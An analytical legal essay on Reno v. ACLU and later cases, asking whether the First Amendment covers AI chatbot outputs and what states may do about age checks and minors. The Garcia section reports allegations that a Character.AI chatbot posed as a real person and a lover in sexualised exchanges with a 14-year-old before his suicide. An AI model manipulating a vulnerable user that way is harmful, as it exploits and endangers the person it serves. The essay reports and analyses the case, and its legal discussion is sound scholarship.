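# Reno v. ACLU (1997) and First Amendment limits on regulating AI outputs

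## Reno v. ACLU: what the Court struck down and why

In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court gave speech on the internet full First Amendment protection. Congress had made it a crime to send or show "indecent" material online where people under 18 could see it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and dozens of other plaintiffs sued, and the Court struck down most of the ban. Legislatures are now writing rules for AI outputs, the text, images, sound and video that generative AI models produce in response to users. Anyone who challenges such a rule in an American court is likely to begin their argument with *Reno*.

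### The First Amendment tests

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and generally binds only the government. A company usually raises no constitutional question by stopping its own chatbot from discussing sex, but a state may well raise one by ordering the company to do so. Much of the work in a free speech case is deciding which test the judges should apply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress.

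How strictly a court reviews a law restricting speech depends mainly on whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject, its message or its effect on the audience. A ban on political posters is an example. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, and few survive, because the government must prove that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a case about what a Colorado counsellor could say to young clients, eight justices of the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that content-based laws are presumptively unconstitutional. Courts apply the milder intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, such as a limit on how loudly a band may play in a public park. These laws stand if they serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

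A few old categories of speech, including fraud, defamation and obscenity, fall outside this protection. The legal meaning of obscenity is much narrower than its everyday one. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions. First, an average person applying community standards would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient", or unhealthily lustful, interest in sex. Second, the work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines. Third, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Adults have a right to send and receive indecent speech, which is sexual or coarse speech that falls short of this test.

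A speech law can also be unconstitutional because it is drafted too broadly or too vaguely. An overbroad law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with speech the legislature may forbid. Courts let people challenge an overbroad law even when the state could lawfully punish their own speech, because the law may scare others out of saying things they have a right to say. A vague law leaves ordinary people unable to tell what it prohibits, or sets a standard so loose that officials can enforce it against whomever they like. The Court once struck down a city ordinance that barred groups on the sidewalk from behaving in a manner "annoying to persons passing by", because people differ in what they find annoying.

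### The Communications Decency Act

Reno concerned two provisions of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 (CDA), part of a long telecommunications statute meant mainly to reduce regulation. Both provisions began as an amendment from the Senate floor. The Senate held its first hearing on the subject only after adopting that amendment, and Senator Leahy complained there that his colleagues had gone in "willy-nilly". Some House members wanted to leave the matter to parents and filtering software. Congress also enacted their substitute as Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post.

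The "indecent transmission" provision made it a crime to send an "obscene or indecent" message to someone the sender knew to be under 18. The "patently offensive display" provision was much broader. It covered material that depicted or described "sexual or excretory activities or organs" in terms patently offensive by community standards, and made it a crime to knowingly send such material to a specific minor or display it online in a way that made it available to minors. Either crime carried a fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

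Defendants could avoid liability by showing that they had taken good-faith, reasonable and "effective" steps to keep minors away, or that they had required a verified credit card, a debit account, an adult access code or an adult identification number.

Twenty plaintiffs sued on 8 February 1996, immediately after the President signed the Act. Another 27, among them the American Library Association, Apple and Microsoft, brought a second suit. In June, a three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania unanimously granted a preliminary injunction in *ACLU v. Reno* (1996). Such an order blocks a law while the case continues, and depends partly on who is likely to win. Judge Dalzell, one of the three, thought that Congress could not regulate indecency on the internet at all. The plaintiffs did not press that view on appeal, and they accepted that the government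 generally has a compelling interest in protecting minors from indecent material. The dispute before the Supreme Court was therefore about the means Congress had chosen.

### The record from 1996

The lower court had made 410 findings of fact, 356 of them from a statement both sides had agreed to, and the justices relied on these findings throughout. About 40 million people used the internet at the time of the trial, and the government expected that number to reach 200 million by 1999. They used email, mailing lists, newsgroups, chat rooms and the World Wide Web, and most of these forums were open to anyone.

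The most important facts concerned how sexual material reached people and how little a sender could learn about them. Users seldom came across it by accident, because reaching it took a series of deliberate steps and a title, description or warning usually appeared first. A sender had no effective way to learn the age of someone reading through email, a newsgroup or a chat room. A website could ask for a credit card or an adult password, but the cost would have forced many noncommercial sites to close, and adults without a credit card would have lost access. The government also offered no evidence that the person entering a card number or password was actually over 18. Filtering software for parents could screen for suggestive words and known sites, though not yet for images, and the lower court expected a reasonably effective version to be widely available soon.

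### Ginsberg, Pacifica and Renton

The government argued that three earlier decisions made the CDA plainly constitutional. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a close look at those decisions instead raised doubts about its constitutionality.

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court had upheld a state law against selling minors under 17 material considered obscene for minors, even if adults could legally buy it. The CDA was broader in four respects. It applied even when a parent consented, whereas New York's law let parents buy such material for their children. It was not limited to commercial sales, as New York's law was. It had no exception for material of value, whereas New York's law covered only material "utterly without redeeming social importance for minors". It also covered 17-year-olds, the minors closest to adulthood.

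*FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) arose from an afternoon radio broadcast of a 12-minute comic monologue called "Filthy Words". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, declared that it could have imposed sanctions on the station, and the Court agreed. But the FCC had supervised radio for decades, its order dealt with when a station could air such a programme rather than whether it could, and nobody faced prison. Radio, unlike the internet, also had a history of receiving less First Amendment protection than any other medium, largely because warnings cannot reliably protect listeners from what is broadcast.

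The third case, *Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), upheld a zoning ordinance that kept adult cinemas out of residential neighbourhoods. The city was concerned about what the Court calls secondary effects, such as crime and falling property values nearby. The government described the CDA as a kind of "cyberzoning". Stevens answered that the Act covered all of cyberspace, and that Congress had passed it to protect children from the primary effect of the words and pictures themselves. A law based on how an audience reacts to speech is content-based, so the CDA was subject to what he called "the most stringent review". A legislature that restricts what a chatbot may tell people will often do so because of how the words might affect them, and under *Reno* that is a reason to apply this stricter review.

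### Why the internet was not like broadcasting

The Court also had to decide whether the internet deserved less protection than print. It had allowed closer regulation of broadcasters because the government had supervised broadcasting extensively from early on, frequencies were scarce, and broadcasts were "invasive," arriving in the home without warning.

The U.S. Supreme Court found that the internet had none of the features that had justified regulating broadcasting. No federal agency supervised it, and its capacity was low-cost and close to unlimited. On invasiveness, Justice Stevens relied on the findings that users take deliberate steps to reach online material, and on *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), which struck down a ban on indecent recorded telephone messages ("dial-a-porn"). The Court said in *Sable* that placing a call is different from turning on a radio and being taken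 by surprise. It concluded in *Reno* that its precedents gave no basis for applying a lower level of scrutiny to the internet.

Two of the three grounds look just as weak for generative AI, which has no long history of broadcast-style supervision and does not depend on scarce frequencies. The third, invasiveness, is less clear. A person has to deliberately open a chatbot and type something, but the reply does not normally come with a title or warning that lets the person turn back.

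### Undefined terms and silent speakers

One provision of the CDA used the word "indecent" and another "patently offensive". Congress defined neither term, and it was unclear how the two related. Stevens asked whether anyone could be confident that a serious discussion of birth control, homosexuality or the consequences of prison rape would be lawful. Because the law was content-based and carried prison sentences, people in doubt were likely to say nothing. The Court did not decide whether the CDA was vague enough to violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, the usual basis for a vagueness claim, but it treated the vagueness as further evidence that Congress had not drafted the law carefully.

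The government replied that "patently offensive" came from the *Miller* test, which nobody considered too vague. This argument is stronger than it may seem, but it leaves out the rest of the test. *Miller* also requires state law to define the sexual conduct specifically, and it protects any work of serious value. Judges can apply the value requirement as a national floor, whatever the local community thinks. A definition with three limits may be clear even when one of those limits is unclear on its own. Stevens gave the example of "trunk", which could mean luggage, part of a tree or a swimming suit, but has a clear meaning in a description of a large grey animal.

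The members of Congress who settled the final text also rejected amendments that would have limited the ban to material "harmful to minors" or to material without redeeming value.

### The burden on adults

The Court's central holding was that the CDA, in trying to keep material from minors, suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to exchange. The government maintained that adults lost nothing, since the law only stopped them from writing to people they knew to be minors. Stevens answered with the example of a chat group with 100 members. If one member is under 18 and the others know it, every indecent message to the group becomes a crime. An opponent of indecent speech could therefore silence the group by logging on and announcing that his 17-year-old child was present.

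The reference to community standards widened the problem, because a message available nationwide would have to satisfy the community most likely to take offence. A parent who emailed birth control information to a 17-year-old at college could go to prison if people in the college town disapproved, even though nobody at home did.

Such a burden is unacceptable if less restrictive alternatives would be at least as effective, and the government had to show that they would not be. The Court listed several alternatives raised in argument: requiring labels ("tags") on indecent material so that parents' software could block it, exempting work of artistic or educational value, allowing for parental choice, and treating commercial websites differently from chat rooms. Congress had made no detailed findings about any of them. Stevens wrote that the Act was "not narrowly tailored if that requirement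 has any meaning at all".

The government also pointed out that speakers shut out of chat rooms and newsgroups could still publish on the Web. Stevens compared this to banning leaflets on certain subjects because people remain free to publish books.

### The defences, and what survived

Neither statutory defence narrowed the law enough to save it. The government suggested that speakers could tag their messages and rely on the good-faith defence. But the Act required their steps to be "effective", the software to read the tags did not yet exist, and no speaker could know whether every guardian in the country would use it. The credit card defence protected commercial pornographers, who already ran card checks, but most noncommercial speakers could not afford them. The defence therefore mainly helped the businesses Congress presumably had most in mind, and did little or nothing for a charity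 publishing advice on safer sex.

As a fallback, the government asked the Court to preserve as much of the law as possible. The Court did so only for the first provision, which banned "obscene or indecent" messages. It removed the words "or indecent" and kept the ban on obscene messages, which the plaintiffs had never disputed Congress could ban outright. It refused to rewrite anything else because the text offered no clear line for narrowing it. Separate federal laws against obscenity and child pornography were unaffected.

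Seven justices joined this opinion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissented in part but agreed that the ban on displaying patently offensive material where minors could see it was unconstitutional, so the Court was unanimous on that point.

### O'Connor's adult zones

O'Connor saw the CDA as an attempt to create "adult zones" on the internet. States had long kept minors out of certain bars, cinemas and shops, and in her view such a law is valid if it does not unduly restrict adults and if minors have no right to the material. Zoning works in the physical world because of geography and identity. A minor has to walk through the door and cannot completely hide his age from the person standing there. On the internet in 1997, people could hide both their identity and their age.

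Justice O'Connor thought the display ban was unconstitutional because speakers had no means of confining their speech to adults, but she did not expect this to last. She called cyberspace "malleable" and noted that engineers were already building gateways that required an adult identification number or a credit card, much as a bouncer checks a driving licence. These gateways were still not available everywhere, and she agreed that the Court had to judge the law by the internet as it then stood.

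O'Connor disagreed with the majority about messages whose sender knows that every recipient is a minor, such as an email to a child or a chat between one adult and several minors. Banning those messages does not restrict speech between adults, so she would have upheld that part of the law as no different from the one in *Ginsberg*. Once a second adult joins the conversation, the ban restricts what adults may say to each other, and she would have struck it down. She also rejected the argument that the CDA violated minors' own rights, a question the majority left open.

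Only two justices took this view, so it is not law, but it fits chatbots better than it fit most of the internet in 1997. A private chatbot session typically has one human participant. If the company knows that this person is 14, a rule about what the chatbot may say in that session does not directly restrict any conversation between adults.

### Old technology and human speakers

Much of the majority's reasoning depended on facts that could change. The credit card defence failed because most speakers could not afford the checks and nobody had shown that they worked. The Court refused to rely on "unproven future technology", which leaves room for a different answer once the technology is proven, and the majority in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) explained Reno partly on this ground. Other parts of the opinion do not depend on technology in the same way, because better age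 checks would not have supplied the definitions or the exception for works of value that the statute lacked.

The justices also assumed that the speakers were people. Stevens described the chat room user as a town crier and the owner of a web page as a pamphleteer, and he repeated the lower court's finding that content on the internet was "as diverse as human thought". The ACLU (1996), celebrating its victory in that court, quoted a passage that called the internet a "never-ending worldwide conversation". Every plaintiff was a person or an organisation with something to say or publish. The government argued that it could restrict these messages, but never that they weren't speech. Nobody in the case had reason to ask what follows when a computer composes the message and no human chooses the words.

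## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether a chatbot's output is speech

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first cases in which an American judge faced the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate and sexualised exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which she accused of helping to build the technology. She alleged that the app manipulated users like her son by posing as a real person and as a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

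Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. The Amendment binds only the government, but it still matters in a private lawsuit because a court that orders someone to pay damages for their words is using government power. The company argued that courts had long rejected similar claims against the makers of books, films and video games, and that claims over a chatbot should be treated the same way. Its lawyers wrote, "The medium makes no difference," in a passage quoted by Courthouse News.

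### The order of May 2025

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando let most of the suit go ahead. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, as Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported.

The judge allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, even though she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the company and its co-defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system that produces a chatbot's text) count as speech. The company had named other media that courts protect, but had not explained which features a chatbot shares with them and why those features matter. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*,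 points out that the heading of that part of the order included the words "at this stage".

Conway also let Garcia's product liability claims proceed, which allege that a manufacturer sold something defective and should pay for the injury it caused. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

A defendant who loses at this stage has no automatic right to appeal, so the company asked for permission. CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), from two digital rights groups, supported the request, as did the *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a free speech organisation. FIRE's brief called Conway's analysis "cursory" and warned that early rulings on a new technology sometimes become the default for decades. The case settled in January 2026 before any appellate court had considered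 the question. Conway's doubts remain on record but bind no other judge. About a dozen suits against OpenAI, which were before a single California court by February 2026, may force another court to decide the question.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, also decided in May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia applied First Amendment law to ChatGPT's false statement that a radio host was an embezzler. She ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host could not prove "actual malice", the degree of fault that the First Amendment requires a public figure to show in a defamation case. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) notes that Cason never reached the question Conway had reserved.

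Lawyers call that a question of coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies to something at all. Courts ask how strongly it protects something only after deciding that it applies. Many uses of words aren't covered. For example, two companies that agree to fix prices do so in words, yet courts decide antitrust cases without any free speech analysis. If AI outputs weren't covered either, a state could ban chatbots from criticising the governor without having to pass any First Amendment test.

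### Justice Barrett's question

Conway drew her doubts from a concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how social media companies remove and rank posts. The U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the claim that the laws were invalid as a whole. But a majority also explained that the First Amendment protects a company's curation of a feed because the company is doing what a newspaper editor does.

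Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, and wrote separately about how much content moderation a company can hand over to software. If its managers decide to remove posts supporting some position and build an algorithm to find them, the choice is still theirs even though the software does most of the deleting. She left open whether any human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when the owners instead tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine what is hateful.

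Barrett's example concerned software that sorts posts written by people, whereas a chatbot composes the text itself. That difference could help either side, because a chatbot's reply is further from any human decision than the removal of a post, but it is also much more obviously something to read. In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) complains that judges have treated Barrett's question as a holding. Besides Conway, he names a North Carolina judge in a case about TikTok and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025).

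The Ninth Circuit case was about SB 976, a California law limiting social media feeds that choose posts for minors based on their past behaviour. In August 2026, a further ruling held that California may regulate personalised feeds for minors. This suggests that a company cannot count on full protection for automated selection just because the selected material is speech. The ruling is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a rule about what a chatbot may say stops the words from being written, whereas a child without a personalised feed can still look up every post in it.

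### The developer as speaker

The obvious candidate for a human speaker is the company that built the model. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson compare it to a newspaper publisher. An AI company chooses training data and then uses human feedback to adjust the model's answers, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets their procedures. Barthold calls these editorial choices and says they clearly fall under *Moody*. He cites Google's image generator, which produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. The public blamed Google, and the company paused the feature. Barthold argues that people saw the pictures as opinions that Google controlled.

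Blame doesn't prove that much, though. People also blame a carmaker for bad brakes, and nobody thinks the brakes express its opinions.

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) makes the fullest argument on the other side. Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, accepts that software can convey its maker's message. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state, wrote the program to do that. But Salib argues that the developer of a language model wants a system that can produce text about almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, and presumably nobody at OpenAI has a message to convey about that. Salib treats an output that matches its developer's opinion as a coincidence, like a stopped watch showing the right time twice a day.

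Salib also thinks that training a model to behave well doesn't turn its words into the company's. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the daughter then says she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother can't stand, nobody takes this as the mother's statement. He rejects the argument that the corporation speaks even if none of its people do. Corporations have speech rights so that people don't lose theirs by incorporating, which means a company cannot claim protection that no human could.

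Barthold's best reply is *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). The organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade let in almost everyone and had no single theme, yet the Court protected their decision to exclude a gay group. The Court said that protection does not depend on a narrow message, and gave Jackson Pollock's paintings as an example. That is a problem for Salib, who often writes as if a speaker must have a particular point to make. But the parade organisers knew who was marching, and Pollock could look at a canvas before he showed it to anyone. A chatbot's user normally reads its answer before anyone at the company does, and the company may never read it.

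The developer's claim therefore looks strongest where the output reflects a decision someone at the company made. If staff train a model to refuse requests for racist jokes, a state order to undo that training would override a human choice much like the ones in *Moody*. Such choices have become more deliberate since Salib wrote. Barthold cites the "constitution" of principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Salib would probably be unmoved, since he doubts that even the words of a computer running an exact digital copy of a person's brain would be that person's own.

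The claim that a chatbot's output is its developer's own speech is weakest for sentences nobody foresaw, and the company may not want to make that claim about them. Character Technologies had little to gain from telling a judge that the messages to Setzer expressed its own views. Goldman remarks that if the defendants were not claiming to be publishers, it was hard to say what their First Amendment role was. Volokh and colleagues concede that the developer's rights are a difficult question, and suggest that courts can avoid it by considering users' rights instead.

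### The user as speaker

Users often want AI output so that they can say something with it, as when they ask for a draft, edit it and publish it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the AI is then simply the person's instrument, and Volokh and colleagues compare it to a camera. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public because the recording lets people tell others what happened, even though the person filming composes nothing in the ordinary sense.

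Salib thinks this confuses asking with speaking. Suppose Amber asks Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem wrongly says that the dish contains cream. The mistake is Betty's. If Amber then chants the poem in the street, it becomes her speech. But a rule about what a model may generate applies before that point, and leaves her free to chant whatever she has. He does accept that a model can be a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, and that rules about such tools face intermediate scrutiny.

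Treating a model as a tool may give more protection than Salib allows. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the tax down even though paper and ink are tools. Salib relies on *Renton*, the adult cinema case, to argue that a ban on weapon-making instructions would be aimed at preventing deaths rather than suppressing ideas. The government made a similar argument in *Reno* and lost, because Congress had been worried about the material's effect on the people who saw it. Instructions are dangerous because people read and follow them, so their harm is closer to the harm in *Reno* than to a cinema's effect on its neighbours.

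None of this would have helped Character Technologies much. Setzer's own messages were his speech, but he was not using the chatbot to prepare something for an audience.

### The right to receive information

Volokh and colleagues rely mainly on the rights of listeners. People have a First Amendment right to read and hear things as well as to say them, and on this view that right applies even if the source has no rights of its own.

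Their best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law required the Post Office to hold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card requesting it. The senders were foreign governments, whose claim to First Amendment rights was doubtful, but the U.S. Supreme Court still struck down the law because it burdened the addressee's rights. Volokh and colleagues add that courts periodically say the dead have no constitutional rights, but nobody would conclude from this that a state may ban Machiavelli's books.

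Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the objection that readers are entitled only to whatever is left after the state regulates the AI company. Los Angeles had punished a bookseller for stocking an obscene book, regardless of whether he knew its contents. The Court reversed his conviction because a bookseller who is liable for the contents of every book will stock fewer books, leaving his customers less to read.

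Humans wrote the words in all of these cases. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes the argument by Garcia's lawyers that output is not speech unless it reflects a human's intent to communicate. The lawyers cited Blackie the Talking Cat, whom a federal appeals court refused in 1983 to treat as a person with free speech rights. Dobson Santiago makes the good point that the court ruled only on the cat's rights, not on those of a person who wanted to listen to it. He asks instead whether the words carry meaning for the reader. A clear explanation of a tax rule does, regardless of who or what wrote it.

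Salib agrees that listeners have an interest. He expressly rejects the conclusion that AI outputs are unprotected, although his title suggests it, and he also rejects the claim by the scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik that outputs are not speech. He thinks of a chatbot as a speaker that has no rights but that Americans may want to hear. Conway left open a more drastic possibility than either Salib or Volokh supports. The two scholars mostly agree on coverage but disagree about the test.

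Salib takes his test from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak, and the government kept him out of the country. The Court recognised the academics' interest in hearing him, but required only a "legitimate and bona fide" reason for the refusal. Sunstein thinks the outcome depended on the government's special power over immigration. In reply, Salib cites *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which a foreign union organiser facing deportation got strong protection because he already lived in the United States and so had speech rights of his own. He also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), a case unrelated to immigration, in which journalists failed to overturn a rule against face-to-face interviews with prisoners of their choice.

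These are careful readings, but neither *Kleindienst* nor *Pell* involved a ban on the ideas themselves. Americans could still read the Marxist's books, and prisoners could still write letters. If a state bars a model from producing some text, the user may have no other way to get it. Salib distinguishes *Lamont* because the law there forced political dissidents to identify themselves. That distinction is fair but incomplete, since the Court spoke of the addressee's right to receive mail. *Lamont* seems the closer precedent on whether the First Amendment covers AI output. It offers much less guidance on how strictly a court should review a ban on machine-written text, because the justices had never encountered such text.

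### What full protection would do to safety laws

Salib wants a gentler test for a practical reason. He expects AI safety laws to restrict outputs directly, because nobody can read a model's internal calculations well enough to regulate those instead. If outputs were fully protected, most such laws would face strict scrutiny. Some would face a rule that lets the state punish dangerous advocacy only if the speaker intended imminent lawless action and was likely to cause it, and a model's developer usually has no such intent. Regulators would also want a safety margin, since users can often coax a model past its training, but a law with a deliberate margin is hard to defend as the least restrictive means. The *Kleindienst* test would avoid most of these problems.

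Barthold answers that the same power would let a hostile administration decide what models say about elections or slavery. Salib's framework offers some protection against this. He doubts that even bans on racist outputs would clearly survive it, because they single out a viewpoint. But "legitimate and bona fide" is a weak standard, and a government that wants to suppress criticism can usually find a respectable reason. Barthold dismisses the possibility of a superhuman AI that wants to harm people as too speculative to plan for, but that doesn't address Salib's worry about humans who misuse ordinary AI.

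Dobson Santiago admits that the listener's right can also protect too much. Nearly every modern product gives its user some information, so companies could use the right to attack ordinary consumer protection rules. He would therefore protect the ideas and information a chatbot communicates but not the way the company designed it. He cites a suit against Omegle, a video chat site that paired strangers at random, including children with adults. The alleged defect was in the matching, which happened before users said anything to each other.

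Conway drew roughly the same line in *Garcia*. It works well enough for a claim that the company failed to warn parents, but badly for a claim that the chatbot was too intimate, because affectionate language designed to hold a lonely teenager's attention is still part of what the chatbot says. Barthold argues that the suicide cases are all fundamentally about the message. He goes too far where the claim is a missing warning, but he is right about the affectionate language, and a court could not avoid the First Amendment there just by calling that language a design feature.

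### Why Reno does not settle coverage

*Reno* plays a small part in this debate. Volokh and colleagues cite it once, to show that the Court has resisted extending the looser rules for broadcasting to other media, and Dobson Santiago cites it for much the same point. It appears in Barthold's paper only in the title of one of his earlier articles. Salib relies on *Kleindienst* and *Pell* for his argument, and on *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) for his worry about safety margins. *Ashcroft* concerned the narrower law that Congress passed after the government lost *Reno*. A lawyer arguing that the First Amendment covers chatbot output would get little from *Reno*, because the government never disputed in that case that the messages were speech.

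The three features of broadcasting that the Court looked for on the internet (a history of regulation, scarce frequencies and invasiveness) don't help decide whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output either. Radio has all three, which is why the government may regulate it more closely, but the First Amendment has always covered it. A chatbot has at most the third, mainly when it starts conversations uninvited. So once a court accepts that AI outputs are covered, *Reno* is a strong reason not to give them less protection merely because they arrive through a new medium. This doesn't refute Salib's argument for a weaker test, which depends on who is speaking, because every speaker in *Reno* was human.

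## Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton: age checks and chatbot rules for minors

If courts decide that the First Amendment covers AI outputs, states will still want to know what they may do to protect children from them. For sexual material, the leading case is now *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 in June 2025 to uphold a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The majority read *Reno* narrowly in reaching that result.

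### The Texas law

The law, H.B. 1181, passed in 2023 with one legislator voting against it. It applies to commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is "sexual material harmful to minors", and requires them to verify that each visitor is at least 18. They can check government-issued identification or use transactional data, such as records of a job or a mortgage. A site that knowingly breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors gain access as a result. At least 21 other states had similar laws by the time of the decision.

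The Texas definition covers material that lawyers call obscene to minors, applying each of the three parts of the *Miller* obscenity test from a minor's perspective. *Ginsberg* allows states to keep this material from children. Adults have a right to see it, but H.B. 1181 requires them to prove their age first. The parties disagreed about how closely a court should examine that burden. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the block, applying a lenient test under which a law stands if any conceivable reason supports it.

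Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that the power to keep material from children includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age, which is also required for alcohol, tattoos and fireworks. Adults therefore have a right to see the material, but not without proving their age. Thomas called the burden on them incidental, like the burden that a general law against destroying draft cards places on a war protester who burns his. He also feared that strict scrutiny, which almost no law survives, would endanger the age checks that shops had carried out for decades.

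The Court's choice of intermediate scrutiny decided the case. The challengers wanted Texas to promote filtering software instead of requiring age checks. Thomas was willing to assume that filters would work at least as well, but upheld the law because intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means.

### How the majority read Reno and Ashcroft

Thomas read *Reno* as a case about a ban. He called the Communications Decency Act's age-check defence illusory because many speakers in 1997 had no workable way to use it. He also distinguished indecent speech from speech that is obscene to minors. The Act covered much non-pornographic material with serious value, so a burden on indecent speech might trigger strict scrutiny even where the same burden on material obscene to minors would not.

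Both distinctions are fair. Texas aimed its law at commercial pornographers, who could already run age checks in 1997.

*Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) is much harder to distinguish. After *Reno*, Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) in 1998, correcting several of the faults the Court had found. COPA applied only to material posted for commercial purposes, and it used the *Miller* test adjusted for minors. A website had a defence if it required a credit card or a digital certificate of age. The Court still left a preliminary injunction against the law in place. Both sides accepted that strict scrutiny applied, and the government had not shown that filters on home computers would protect children less well. The Court did not make a final ruling on COPA, partly because the factual record was more than five years old.

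Thomas classed COPA as a ban too. Because the age check was only a defence, prosecutors could charge a website that had checked every visitor, and the website would have to prove at trial that it had done so. Under the Texas law, the state has to prove that the website did not check ages. Thomas added that nobody in *Ashcroft* had disputed which test applied, and that the justices of 1997 and 2004 could not have foreseen what the internet would become. Two in five American households had internet access in 1999, and by 2024, 95 percent of teenagers had access to a smartphone.

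### Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, called COPA a "near-twin" of the Texas law. She counted four cases, including *Reno* and *Ashcroft*, in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a law that limited adults' access to sexual material to protect children. In one of them, *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Court said that content-based burdens must pass the same test as content-based bans. She wrote that treating the age check as a defence, rather than as something the state must disprove, will matter only when a jury finds the evidence evenly balanced.

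She also thought the majority's reasoning was circular. Thomas reasoned that age checks do not directly burden adults' rights because adults never had a right to avoid them, but whether adults had that right was the question the Court was supposed to answer. She also rejected the comparison between an online check and showing ID at the door of a club, since a website can sell its records of what each visitor watched or lose them to hackers.

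Thomas replied that Kagan accepted *Ginsberg*, in which the Court applied the most lenient test to a law punishing an adult for what he sold. He reasoned that some content-based limits on adults must therefore escape strict scrutiny. He conceded in a footnote that bans and burdens get the same scrutiny when speech is fully protected, but argued that the difference between them matters when the First Amendment protects speech only in part.

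A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case concludes that the Court departed from clear precedent. That seems right about *Ashcroft*, where the definition of the material and the role of the age check were almost the same as in the Texas law. But the justices disagreed less in practice than their language suggests. Kagan thought Texas might well win under strict scrutiny if filters were less effective than age checks, and wanted the state to prove it.

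The comment also argues that the decision will have little effect outside pornography, because Thomas's reasoning applies only to speech that a state may keep from minors but not from adults. Sexual material is the only speech of that kind the Court has recognised. His footnote supports this, since under it an age check for fully protected speech would not qualify for the more lenient test merely because adults can pass it.

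### Brown and the fight over social media

For nonsexual material, the most important precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, using a definition adapted from the obscenity test. The Court refused to treat violence like obscenity and said that a legislature may not suppress protected speech solely to shield the young from ideas or images it considers unsuitable. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. Its studies showed at best small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing.

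Many states have since restricted minors' use of social media, and judges disagree about how far *Brown* limits such laws. Virginia limited under-16s to one hour a day on each platform unless a parent changed the limit. In February 2026, a federal trial court in the Eastern District of Virginia blocked the law in *NetChoice v. Jones*, at the request of NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube. The judge found that the law was content-based because it exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports, entertainment or online shopping. The law also favoured programmes selected by a company over videos posted by users. For example, a child could watch a long religious programme on a streaming service, but not a church service of the same length on YouTube.

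Virginia argued that the law only helped parents. The judge answered that a state may enforce a rule that parents have made, but may not make the rule itself and leave parents to override it. She held that the law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. Her reasoning on alternatives is less convincing. She suggested that parents could restrict their children's phones, but they could do that for almost anything a child does online, and Virginia's complaint was that parents weren't using the controls they had.

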